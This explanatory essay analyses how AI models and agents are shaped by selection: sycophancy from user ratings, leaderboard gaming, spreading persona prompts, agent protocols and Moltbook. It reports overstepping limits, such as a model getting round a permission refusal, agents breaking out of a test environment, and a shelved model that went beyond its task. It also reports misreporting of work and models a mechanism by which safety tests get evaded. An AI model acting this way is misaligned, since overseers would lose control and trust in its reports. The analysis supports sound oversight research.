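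OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company then gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users.

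Training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was adaptation by one model, whereas the decision to launch was selection between two versions. OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than testers' doubts, and the new version replaced the old one in a service with 500 million weekly users. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This is likely to cause trouble because an answer's consequences can come long after the feedback. A user can press thumbs-up within seconds, but someone who leaves a job on a chatbot's encouragement may not regret it for months. If vendors select on the first reaction, an answer that pleases now and harms later has an advantage over one that does the reverse.

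There is good evidence that users' approval helped the update survive, because the company admitted it in an account of its own mistake. The evidence about causes is weaker, because the company called its explanation an early assessment and did not report how many test users preferred the new version or by how much. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the test users may have liked something other than the flattery. In that case, the flattery would have spread as a correlated response.

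### Votes on a public leaderboard

Users also vote on models directly. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which accounts for each opponent's strength. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of their contests, and one that leads by 17 points should win about 52 percent.

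*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined two million of these contests and 243 models, and found that some companies could test many private variants and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. This is population selection in which the company decides which variant to keep, using scores from voters.

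Such a company selects partly for luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which corresponds to a standard error of about 10. If a company tested 27 equally good variants with errors of that size, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

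When variants really differ, the company selects for those differences as well as for luck. Two versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, although internal tests had rated both as strong candidates for release. How much a company can gain this way is uncertain. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but in another they report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20.

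Companies can also train on what voters ask and prefer. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than 30 percent. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0 to 70 percent increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the leaderboard, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The benefits on other tasks were limited. This is good evidence that a model can become better at pleasing these voters without becoming much better in general.

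The study's first author and several co-authors worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared less often than its competitors. The experiment with identical copies is still persuasive, because it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the site's policies. The data end in April 2025, so the findings describe the leaderboard as it was then.

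*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes from this work that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical questions, not how models perform in long tasks with real consequences. It seems right about long tasks, since a vote after a short exchange can't reflect how a month-long project turned out. But the claim about persuasiveness goes beyond the findings of Singh and colleagues, because a model can win votes with a clear and correct answer as well as by persuading people of something false.

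### Personas that users pass on

Users can also copy part of an agent themselves by posting a prompt for others to try. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, claims that this happened with what she calls Spiral Personas, chatbot characters that talk about spirals, recursion and their own awakening. According to Lopez, many of their users shared "seeds", short prompts designed to produce a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Some also shared "spores", collections of text that let a particular persona continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. She tried a few seeds with ChatGPT 5, and they worked about half the time.

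The unit of selection here is the text of the seed, and its fitness depends on several steps. Suppose 40 people read a seed, 5 try it, and it works for half of those 5. If a quarter of the people it works for post a seed of their own, each seed leaves about 0.6 new ones and the line dies out. If half of them post one, each seed leaves 1.25 and the line grows. A small difference in how strongly a persona encourages posting could therefore decide whether its seed spreads.

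Nobody seems to have measured these quantities. Lopez says she looked through hundreds if not thousands of possible accounts, mostly on Reddit. A search like this can show that such users exist but not how common they are, and it tends to find the people who post the most. Gizmodo also reported on the personas, but its article relies on her account and isn't independent confirmation.

A bias in one model could also explain the spirals, without any selection among seeds. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase at the start of April. She suspects that an update to GPT-4o on 27 March caused the increase, and she believes that GPT-4o was nearly the only model to produce these personas without prompting. If one model steers many separate conversations towards the same themes, similar personas will appear among users who have never seen each other's prompts, even if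 seeds hardly ever spread.

*Persona Parasitology*, an essay that responds to Lopez, treats the spreading text as a parasite. What selection would favour depends on how the text spreads. If a persona persists through a long private relationship, it does better when its user stays well enough to keep talking. If it spreads through public posts, the user only has to function long enough to post, so the persona can do more harm and still spread. If the text spreads by entering the training data of future models, what happens to the user after the upload doesn't affect its spread. In any of these cases the persona could be sincere and kind, because selection acts on whether the text gets copied.

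The essay predicts that distinct strains should appear, each suited to a different route. It says that personas still looking much the same in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection, although differences could take longer to appear if few people are involved. Even distinct strains would not clearly show selection, since different models might produce different personas. A more direct test would be to post several seeds in similar places, run them all on the same model, and count how many new seeds descend from each.

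## How communication protocols shape selection

A seed prompt spreads only if people who might paste it into a chatbot see it, which depends on the rules of the website where it appears. Agents also interact under shared rules, called protocols, for how they find, identify, address and pay one another or use tools. A protocol does not select among variants directly, but it determines which agents a client can compare, which agents meet, and what they can pass to one another.

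Clients select among agents, but the directory they use determines which of their preferences they can act on. If a directory of translation agents shows each agent's price but not its error rate, a client that would pay more for accuracy can't select for it. If the directory adds error rates, that client starts to favour accurate agents, while a client that cares only about price still picks the cheapest.

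### The two main protocols

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents with tools and data. The agent's software requests a list of tools from a server, which returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. When the language model picks a tool, the software sends the tool's name and inputs to the server, and the server returns the result.

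Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents with one another. Each agent publishes an "agent card" at a fixed address on its website. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, a valid card lists at least one skill and a working address for messages. A client agent reads the card and sends a message containing text, files or structured data. The other agent can answer at once, or it can open a task, report its progress and send back the finished work. The Agentic AI Foundation notes in a post that A2A does not describe what happens inside the agent doing the work.

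Communication protocols affect what developers can copy from rival agents. In A2A, an agent's card is public, so any developer can copy the wording of a successful one, but the protocol gives no access to the prompt or memory behind it. If many developers copy the same wording, clients can infer less about quality from the cards. MCP separates tools from the agents that use them, so a mediocre prompt that came bundled with a good tool loses its advantage once every agent can connect to that tool.

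The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts both MCP and A2A. It announced its formation under the non-profit Linux Foundation in December 2025, with MCP as a founding project (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Google had already given A2A to the Linux Foundation, and *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. More than 150 organizations back A2A, including direct competitors.

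### Discovery and ranking

An agent card helps only if clients find it. The MCP project opened an official registry of servers in September 2025. Its maintainers can remove spam and malicious entries but leave most rating and ranking to other directories. Which servers come first then depends on those directories or on the client's own language model.

Suppose a directory lists ten agents. Clients take the top one half the time and otherwise pick any of the ten at random, so the top agent gets 55 percent of the jobs and each of the others gets 5 percent. The top agent does 80 percent of its jobs well, and a newcomer lower on the list does 90 percent well. If the directory sorts agents by the number of jobs done well, the top agent adds 44 successes for every hundred jobs across the directory and the newcomer adds 4.5, so the better agent never catches up. If the directory sorts the same agents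 by success rate, and clients choose as before, the newcomer should move up once it has done enough jobs for the difference to show.

Language models can also choose poorly. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), researchers led by Gagan Bansal at Microsoft built a simulated market where customers' agents hired businesses' agents. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as offering better quality. When a market delivers proposals as they arrive, this bias selects for speed. If the market instead collected proposals for a minute and shuffled them, the bias would remain, but it would not favour any particular kind of business.

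The wording of a tool's listing also affects how often agents choose it. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025), Kazem Faghih and colleagues edited only the tools' descriptions, and GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B then used the edited tools over ten times as often as the originals. When a protocol offers descriptions as the main basis for choice, selection therefore acts much more strongly on the description than on the tool's quality, unless clients also record how well each tool worked.

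### Names and records

An agent's performance record is useful only if it stays attached to that agent. Suppose a directory removes an agent's name after the agent's first botched job, and that careless agents botch one job in ten while careful ones botch one in a hundred. If owners can immediately relist a removed agent under a new name, both kinds work all the time, and the removals do not affect which kind spreads.

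Now suppose an agent with a new name must wait the length of ten jobs before it can work. Careless agents then work 50 percent of the time and careful ones 91 percent. If agents leave copies in proportion to the time they work, careful agents grow from 10 to 69 percent of the population in five rounds. The directory applies the same rule in both cases, but it selects for care only when agents with new names have to wait.

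Friedman and Resnick analysed this problem for people on the early internet in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*. Nobody can tell whether a newcomer is honest or a cheat with a new name. One solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have a good record.

Suppose again that an agent gains 3 by receiving help and loses 1 by giving it. If everyone trusts newcomers, a cheat that changes its name after every meeting gains 3 each time, while honest agents gain 2. If newcomers must first help someone and get nothing back, the cheat loses 1, gains 3 and starts again, for an average of 1 per meeting. An honest agent goes through this only once. If it lasts ten meetings, it averages 1.7, not counting what it may later gain from newcomers. If it lasts only two, it averages 0.5. The convention therefore hurts short-lived agents most, and many software agents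 exist for a single task.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no kinder rule can sustain significantly more cooperation than the dues-paying convention. The proof assumes a large number of players who meet at random, have finite lives, can change their names, and occasionally make mistakes. It concerns equilibria, in which no player gains by changing its behaviour, so it does not establish that a population of copied agents would arrive at the dues-paying convention. Changing the assumptions can avoid this limit. One option is an entry fee, which makes it safer to trust newcomers but keeps out those who would earn little. Another is to give each person one free pseudonym per community that they cannot replace.

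Names also help determine the unit of selection. If a track record belongs to an owner, all of that owner's agents share it, from best to worst, and clients select among owners. If it belongs to one running agent, the owner can delete that agent and start an identical one with a clean record, so clients can't hold a failure against the lineage. A registry that listed only fixed teams would make teams compete as wholes, much as the reeds in a pond make bacterial mats compete as wholes in Rainey's ecological scaffolding.

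When names are easy to register, one person can also pose as many participants, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. In the earlier example of peer grading, four colluding agents among ten could outscore honest ones. A single owner could do the same without accomplices by registering four names.

### Who meets whom

If cooperators mostly meet one another, they can keep the benefits of cooperation among themselves. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found a condition for this when each individual interacts only with its neighbours on a network. A cooperator pays a cost c to give each neighbour a benefit b, and a defector gives nothing. With k neighbours each, selection favours cooperation if

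b/c > k

A cooperator gives up c for each of its k neighbours, or kc in total. Copies stay near their parents, so a cooperator tends to have cooperating neighbours. When it competes with a defector for a free place, it has on average one more cooperating neighbour, and so receives b more in help. Selection therefore favours cooperation if b exceeds kc. This is the earlier condition b(p − r) > c with p − r equal to 1/k, because the network raises the share of meetings in which cooperators receive help to 1/k above that of defectors.

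The rule assumes a large population, a fixed network, and weak selection, meaning that payoffs change reproduction only slightly. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, give a version that also works for smaller populations. For N individuals with k neighbours each, it is

(N/k − 2)b > (N − 2)c

"Favoured" here means that a single cooperator among defectors is more likely to take over than a single defector among cooperators. For 100 agents, the formula gives these thresholds:

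| Neighbours per agent | Benefit must exceed cost by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 4.26 |
| 10 | 12.25 |
| 20 | 32.7 |
| 50 or more | No benefit is large enough |

If help is worth three times its cost, selection favours cooperation among agents with two neighbours each and opposes it among agents with four.

How agents replace one another matters just as much. The rule holds if a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the place, with successful ones more likely to fill it. An operator would do something similar by retiring agents at random and replacing each with a copy of one of its regular partners, chosen partly by performance. Allen and colleagues show that cooperation is never favoured, whatever the benefit, if a successful agent instead copies itself over one of its own partners, chosen without regard to performance. Agents then in effect compete with the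 neighbours they help, which cancels the gains from clustering.

An open directory through which any agent can hire any other makes nearly everyone a potential neighbour, which is the worst case for cooperation in the table. However, the outcome depends on how agents divide their time among neighbours, which Allen and colleagues measure with an effective number of neighbours. If an agent spends half its time with one partner and a tenth with each of five others, its six contacts count as about 3.3. In one of their simulated networks, individuals had 5.6 neighbours on average, but the effective number for the whole network was 2.47. A protocol that made it easy to return to a previous partner could therefore favour cooperation without closing the directory to anyone.

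Real agents can also retaliate, check reputations or leave, but the model includes none of these options. Its thresholds apply to agents that always help or never help, so they are a poor guide to how many contacts a commercial agent should have.

Agents may also communicate in ways their designers did not plan. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that test agents meant to work in isolation had shared ideas on an unsanctioned message board.

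### Agents that do not speak the standard

Two agents can't trade if neither understands the other's messages. Suppose 90 percent of agents use protocol A and 10 percent use protocol B, they meet at random, and each gets work only from agents that share its protocol. An A agent then gets nine times as much work as an equally good B agent. If agents leave copies in proportion to their earnings, and every job pays the same, B's share falls to 1.2 percent after one round. If B agents earned twice as much per job, B's share would still fall to 2.4 percent, and they would have to earn nine times as much to keep its share at 10 percent.

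This is the opposite of the frequency dependence in the hawk-dove game, because a type does better as it becomes more common. A protocol may win simply because it started with more users. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, expect such network effects to be crucial for adoption, and note that Google introduced A2A with a number of large companies. IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025.

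A server can automatically reject a badly formed message without anyone judging the sender. This is the strongest objection to the claim that protocols don't select among agents, but a rejection matters only as much as the work the sender loses. If only three hobbyists use a standard, agents that don't support it lose almost nothing. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps. An app's agent that doesn't support A2A can't receive tasks from Celia through that link. The pressure to support A2A comes from Huawei's decision and the number of people who use its phones.

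Agents that can use both protocols can weaken the effect. In the example, such an agent could work with everyone, so it would do slightly better than an A agent. Language models may make this easier. Chan and colleagues describe a scheme in which agents negotiate in ordinary language and then agree on a more efficient format. The first stable version of A2A, released in March 2026, also lets agents negotiate which version to use.

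### Messages that get copied

Messages between agents can be units of selection, like the seeds that users post. A message that tells its readers to repost it may spread better among agents that follow instructions than among agents that ignore them.

Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli studied how names spread in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). In a typical experiment, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs, and each picked a name from a list of ten. An agent's score rose if the two names matched and fell if they didn't. The agents remembered only their own last five meetings, and nobody told them they belonged to a larger group. The study tested four models, and populations of each settled on a shared name within a few dozen rounds.

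Rewarding agents for matching favours whichever name is already common, so if all names start out equal, different ones should win in different runs. But in experiments by Ashery and colleagues, some names won much more often than others, even when single agents with empty memories showed no preference. The bias appeared only once agents had a history to respond to, so testing agents one at a time would have missed it. It resembles mutation bias because it comes from how the model turns past messages into new ones. A large enough minority of added agents that always used a different name could overturn an established convention, but the size needed varied greatly between models.

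Pairing agents at random exposes each one to the whole population over time, which helps them all settle on one name. If the agents had met only within four separate groups, each group could have kept a different name.

Removing selection shows what rewriting does by itself. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (Perez et al., 2024) describes a simulator in which agents read stories from their neighbours on a network and write new ones. The experimenter sets the network, the agents' personalities and the instructions for using what they read. The simplest network is a chain, in which each agent passes its text to the next, as in the game of telephone. Every text then has exactly one successor, so all texts have the same fitness. The covariance term in the Price equation is therefore zero, and any consistent change must come from transmission.

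The changes can be large. In a follow-up, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez and colleagues tracked the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of texts along such chains. Small shifts at each step added up and moved texts towards values typical of the model. The effect was stronger when the instructions were open-ended, and stronger for toxicity than for length. For example, if each rewrite moves a text 10 percent of the way towards the model's preferred tone, only 12 percent of the original difference remains after twenty rewrites.

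### Moltbook

The largest public experiment with agents' messages has been Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for agents. It opened in late January 2026, and Meta acquired it in March, according to a Reuters report listed in *Form Without Function* (2026). An agent's owner writes a file that sets its personality, and Moltbook provides another file that suggests topics. The agent typically wakes every four hours or more, reads a feed of posts, and may write something. Within days of the site's opening, journalists reported that agents had founded a religion, claimed consciousness and declared hostility to humanity.

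Researchers disagree about whether this behaviour was the agents' own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats Moltbook as a society of language-model agents that runs without human involvement. *When Agents Talk* (2026) warns that ordinary scripts may generate some posts, and that files supplied by the agents' owners determine what the agents believe and discuss. The site's security failures support the more cautious view. An exposed database showed that about 17,000 human accounts ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, and that people could post as any agent.

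*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to separate autonomous accounts from human-influenced ones using the timing of their posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while one that a person prompts should post irregularly. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's intervals between posts by their mean, and counted values below 0.5 as autonomous and above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent looked autonomous and 54.8 percent looked human-influenced. The rest were unclear, and another 46,094 accounts had posted too little to classify.

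The method is sensible, but the evidence that it works is weak. Li's main check uses a shutdown after which every agent had to log in again. Li reports in one passage that human-influenced accounts returned first, making up 87.7 percent of those that posted in the first six hours, but in another that autonomous agents resumed posting before their human operators did. Li also calls it a 44-hour shutdown, although the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. The timing labels did not correlate with promotional language or other surface signs of human involvement.

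Li also traced six popular themes to the first account that posted each one, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. But only four of those accounts had a timing label. If 15.3 percent of accounts are autonomous, four accounts chosen at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time. Li's other argument is that most themes became rarer after the shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents. Posts about consciousness fell from 10.2 to 4.0 percent. However, the phrase "my human" fell even more, from 17.2 to 4.4 percent, and Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's own topic file. So a fall after the shutdown doesn't show whether a theme came from a person's prompting or the site's.

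A shared file can make a phrase common without any agent copying another, as a model's own bias can with Spiral Personas. The topic file invited agents to share something they had helped their human with, which may explain why the phrase "my human" was common. Mass posting can have a similar effect. Four accounts wrote 32 percent of the comments Li first collected, nearly all on a single day, and Li suspects that one operator ran them. Li also cites an earlier finding that about a third of messages were duplicates of viral templates. These templates might be replicators, but one would first have to rule out scripts and shared files.

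Votes on Moltbook probably exerted less selection pressure than they seem to. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10 percent of posts received 96.64 percent of upvotes. Yet few agents in Li's sample first met through popular posts. New posts with fewer than ten upvotes accounted for 85.9 percent of first contacts, and trending posts for only 0.5 percent. Li collected only 11.6 percent of all comments and favoured busy discussions, so the exact figures may be off.

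Moltbook's feed also gave agents little chance to build relationships. When one agent commented on another's post, the other returned the comment only about 1 percent of the time, compared with 20 to 30 percent in human social networks. At that rate, reciprocity could hardly have favoured helpful agents. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the site may be a thin imitation of human exchange, or that agents may socialise differently. A feed that showed agents the replies of earlier partners would help to show which explanation is right.

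### Building selection into infrastructure

Some researchers want to design protocols so that well-behaved agents do better. Chan and colleagues propose "agent infrastructure", systems outside the agents that attribute agents' actions to someone, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. Their proposals include certificates that state, for example, which tools an agent can use or how it handles private information. If clients dealt only with agents that had good certificates, developers would have a reason to build agents that qualify.

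TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did not check them, and one study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A bad site can get an unchecked seal as easily as a good one, and may need it more. Selecting for the seal could then favour the sites it was supposed to weed out.

Other proposals change what agents gain or lose. An oversight layer lets a person or program stop an agent's actions, and its records could show which agents overseers stop most often. Insurers could then charge more to cover those agents, making unreliable agents more expensive to run. Rollbacks would undo harmful transactions, so a seller could not keep money it had gained by deception. Chan and colleagues warn that easy rollbacks might also make developers and users less careful, because someone else would bear the cost of mistakes. Both measures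 can help even if few others adopt them, unlike agent identity numbers, which are useless unless other parties recognize them.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) are concerned that users in a market of agents may see only the agent that delivers an answer, although several others contributed. If that agent alone gets the credit, the market does not select for good work further down the chain. They propose passing credit back to each contributor according to how useful its part was. This would expose hidden agents to selection for quality, provided someone can measure usefulness. Otherwise, an agent that only makes its contribution look important could gain as much as one that helps.

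The paper also proposes that agents carry signed credentials that record, for example, completed transactions. A marketplace would issue the credential, and later clients would verify its signature. Regulators could revoke credentials, and the law might forbid trade with unregistered agents. To stop one person from claiming many shares of a common resource, a market could require proof that each account belongs to a different person. But the paper also describes throwaway identifiers for temporary agents, which would bring back the problem of easily replaced pseudonyms wherever clients accept them.

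Another proposal concerns how closely the agents' economy connects with the human one, which Tomašev and colleagues call its permeability. Agents could trade in their own currency, and people could supervise its exchange for ordinary money or computing time. This exchange is especially important for selection, because an agent that grows rich by trickery inside the market leaves more copies only if it can use its wealth to buy computing time or persuade an owner to run more of them. But a completely sealed market would be useless, so designers face a trade-off.

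This infrastructure is much better developed for helping agents find work than for attaching consequences to their failures. A2A is in use in phones, finance and supply chains, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which has an interest in reporting wide adoption. Google Cloud and PayPal are adding a way to authorize payments. By contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judges infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour to be less mature. As recently as May 2026, *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) claimed to be the first work to formalize the problem of tracing an agent to its owner. Its method plants distinctive text where the agent will read it, so that the model provider can search for that text and identify the account. The method worked well in tests on real agents, but it depends on the provider's cooperation.

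The stable version of A2A allows signed agent cards, which let a client check who published a card. The signature doesn't prove that the agent can do what the card lists. It also may not stop an owner with a bad record from registering another web address and publishing a new signed card there. An address costs a few dollars a year, which would deter few owners unless clients distrusted newcomers or the law required someone to keep records.

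## Developers, auditors and regulators as selectors

Customers and directories can choose only among the agents available to them. Many of those agents run on models from a few large developers, so a developer that keeps, changes or withdraws one model can affect thousands of agents at once. Auditors, insurers and governments can make it easier or harder for a developer to keep a model in service.

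### From training run to successor

A developer makes several decisions during a model's life that affect which models persist, and what it copies differs from one to the next.

| Decision | What the developer keeps or copies | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which training run to continue | A saved state of the weights (a checkpoint) and the training recipe | Scores during training, costs, small trial runs |
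| Whether staff may use the model | Running copies inside the company | Internal tests of ability and behaviour |
| Whether to release it | Running copies for customers | Internal tests, outside reviews, expected sales |
| How to restrict it | The same weights, with narrower access or more safeguards | Estimates of the harm that misuse could do |
| When to retire it | No new copies, though the weights may stay in storage | Usage, running costs, complaints |
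| Whether to reuse it | Weights, outputs or judgements that go into a successor | Whether the successor improves |

Developers' early decisions are mostly invisible to outsiders. If a developer abandons a training run, its checkpoint leaves no descendants, and people outside the company may never hear of it. But a model can do harm without ever being released, and a test at the point of release would never apply to such a model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. According to Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian news report, an internal research model that OpenAI had not meant to release played a main part.

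OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to tighten security. A pause that stops every run equally doesn't change any variant's share, so it counts as selection only if some runs resume and others don't.

OpenAI also began to test models before most of its staff could use them. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the flagship model it released in September, describes tests that can block internal use and compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, after a second model refused the agent permission to run a command, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 percent of runs and Astra in none. In another, the agent met an obstacle such as an access error, and Sol looked for a way round it in 64 percent of runs, compared with 19 percent for Astra. A third test planted a forbidden shortcut near some very hard hacking problems. Sol attacked the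 shortcut in 55.4 percent of runs and Astra in none, although Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3 percent. OpenAI cautions that a zero in such a narrow test doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

OpenAI released Astra with restrictions: it refuses advanced cybersecurity work, such as writing a working attack on a software flaw, though OpenAI plans to give vetted specialists looser access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes the company's justification for the release, that the new safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Such restrictions affect what customers can do with the model, but the developer can still use its abilities to build the next one.

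Retiring a model also may not remove it permanently. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model behind the sycophantic update, from ChatGPT in February 2026. It based the decision on usage rather than safety, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. OpenAI had tried to remove GPT-4o the previous August but brought it back after users complained. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists, so it could run a retired model again after withdrawing it from customers.

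Older models can also shape newer ones without passing on any weights. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that earlier models played a substantial role in Astra's training, and 24tv.ua's *OpenAI випустила GPT-6 Astra* reports that a vice-president described using them to oversee it. In the system card, an older model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, checks Astra's reasoning for signs that Astra is tailoring its behavior to the test. A predecessor can therefore act as an evaluator, and what it misses affects which successors are rated well.

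Outsiders can also continue a model's lineage by training their own model on its answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that such a copy can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. The original's hidden reasoning is especially useful for training a copy. In an internal test, attackers recovered it in 54.0 percent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2 percent against a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures don't cover final answers, which anyone with access to the model can still collect. Retiring a model also doesn't remove the models that others have already trained on it.

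### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not go ahead with the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous version. The model sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on those two points.

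Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports an improvement as well: Jain remarked that the model had become less inclined to avoid tasks. This may be connected to its overreach, because a model that is less ready to give up may also be more ready to push past a limit. The system card for GPT-6 Astra somewhat supports this, as it attributes most misbehaviour in coding to overeagerness and a permissive reading of instructions. If so, overreach was a correlated response to training for persistence. But OpenAI has not released the figures needed to test this, and one model is too few to establish a correlation.

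OpenAI kept releasing related models. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*, covered the release of GPT-6.1 Sol a day after the announcement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covered another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. A shared version number does not prove shared weights, so neither release shows that the shelved model had descendants. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had meanwhile paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it after cutting off the models' internet access.

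Shelving a product does not require anyone to delete it. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model of GPT-6.1, the version that exists before the last stages of training, for further training. It does not appear to have said whether GPT-6.2 descends from it, and the answer matters for what the decision removed:

- If OpenAI continued from the finished weights of GPT-6.1, the successor began with all its habits, and new training had to remove the unwanted ones.
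- If it went back to the base model, habits acquired in the last stages disappeared, but any tendency towards them in the base model remained.
- If it started from other weights and used GPT-6.1 only to write or grade training examples, the successor could inherit only what those examples and grades conveyed.

The lineage survived in the first two cases, and part of its behaviour may have survived in the third. The shelved model would then resemble Harris's programs that had low immediate fitness but successful descendants.

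OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 suggests that the problem did not go away completely. The card, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the model about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. A similar fault was among those that had counted against the shelved GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may have it in a much milder form, since the card compares it with GPT-6 and not with GPT-6.1. Without figures for all three models, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 improved enough to pass or OpenAI gave more weight to its strengths.

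OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 was easier to manipulate into answering dangerous requests, and it adjusted what the model refuses. The failed test changed the variant without removing it. This is probably the more common outcome, because a developer that has paid for a large training run has good reason to repair the model.

### What an imperfect test selects for

Suppose 10 percent of the variants that reach a test are harmful, and the test catches 90 percent of these without failing any harmless ones. Of 1,000 variants, 900 harmless and 10 harmful ones pass, so about 1.1 percent of the passing variants are harmful. Whether this share stays low depends on why the 10 harmful variants passed.

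The harmful variants that passed may have been lucky. Suppose the operator repeatedly copies, edits and retests the variants that pass, and the edits turn 10 percent of the harmless copies harmful in each round. If each harmful variant has an independent 10 percent chance of passing each test, the harmful share of the variants that pass settles at about 1.2 percent.

Alternatively, one in ten new harmful variants may have a trait that always gets it past the test, while the other nine always fail. If copies inherit the trait, the result is very different:

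| Harmful share of variants that pass | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing is luck | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Passing is inherited | 1.1% | 2.3% | 6.5% | 15.7% | 41.9% |

Evading variants first make up more than half of the population in the 23rd round. They make no more copies than harmless variants do, but their share grows because harmless variants keep losing a tenth of their copies to harmful edits and evading variants lose none.

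By the tenth round, the test catches only 35 percent of harmful variants, down from 90. The operator might not notice, because the number of failures per hundred variants tested has only fallen from 9 to about 8, which could look like a small improvement in safety.

This calculation assumes that copies inherit evasion perfectly, that no later edit makes an evader harmless, that evasion carries no disadvantage, and that the population is large enough for drift to be negligible. It also assumes a steady supply of harmful edits. Without new ones, the test would catch nothing after the first round, and the evaders' share would stay at 1.1 percent unless they had some other advantage. If users liked the harmful behaviour enough to give evaders 10 percent more copies per round, evaders would make up more than half the population after another 48 rounds. A test that failed some harmless variants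 by mistake would also help evaders.

A second check can change the outcome even if it misses most evaders in each round. If it catches half of them per round, the harmful share settles at 1.2 percent. If it catches a fifth, the share settles at 7.4 percent, and if it catches a tenth or fewer, the share keeps growing. In this example, the check contains the evaders only if it removes them faster than harmful edits deplete the harmless lines.

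A second check works only if evaders don't learn to pass it too. Varying it makes a trick that suits one test less likely to help with the next. Unannounced tests address a different trait, the ability to recognize that a test is under way. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected laboratory tests and cut emissions during them, and measurements on ordinary roads helped to expose it.

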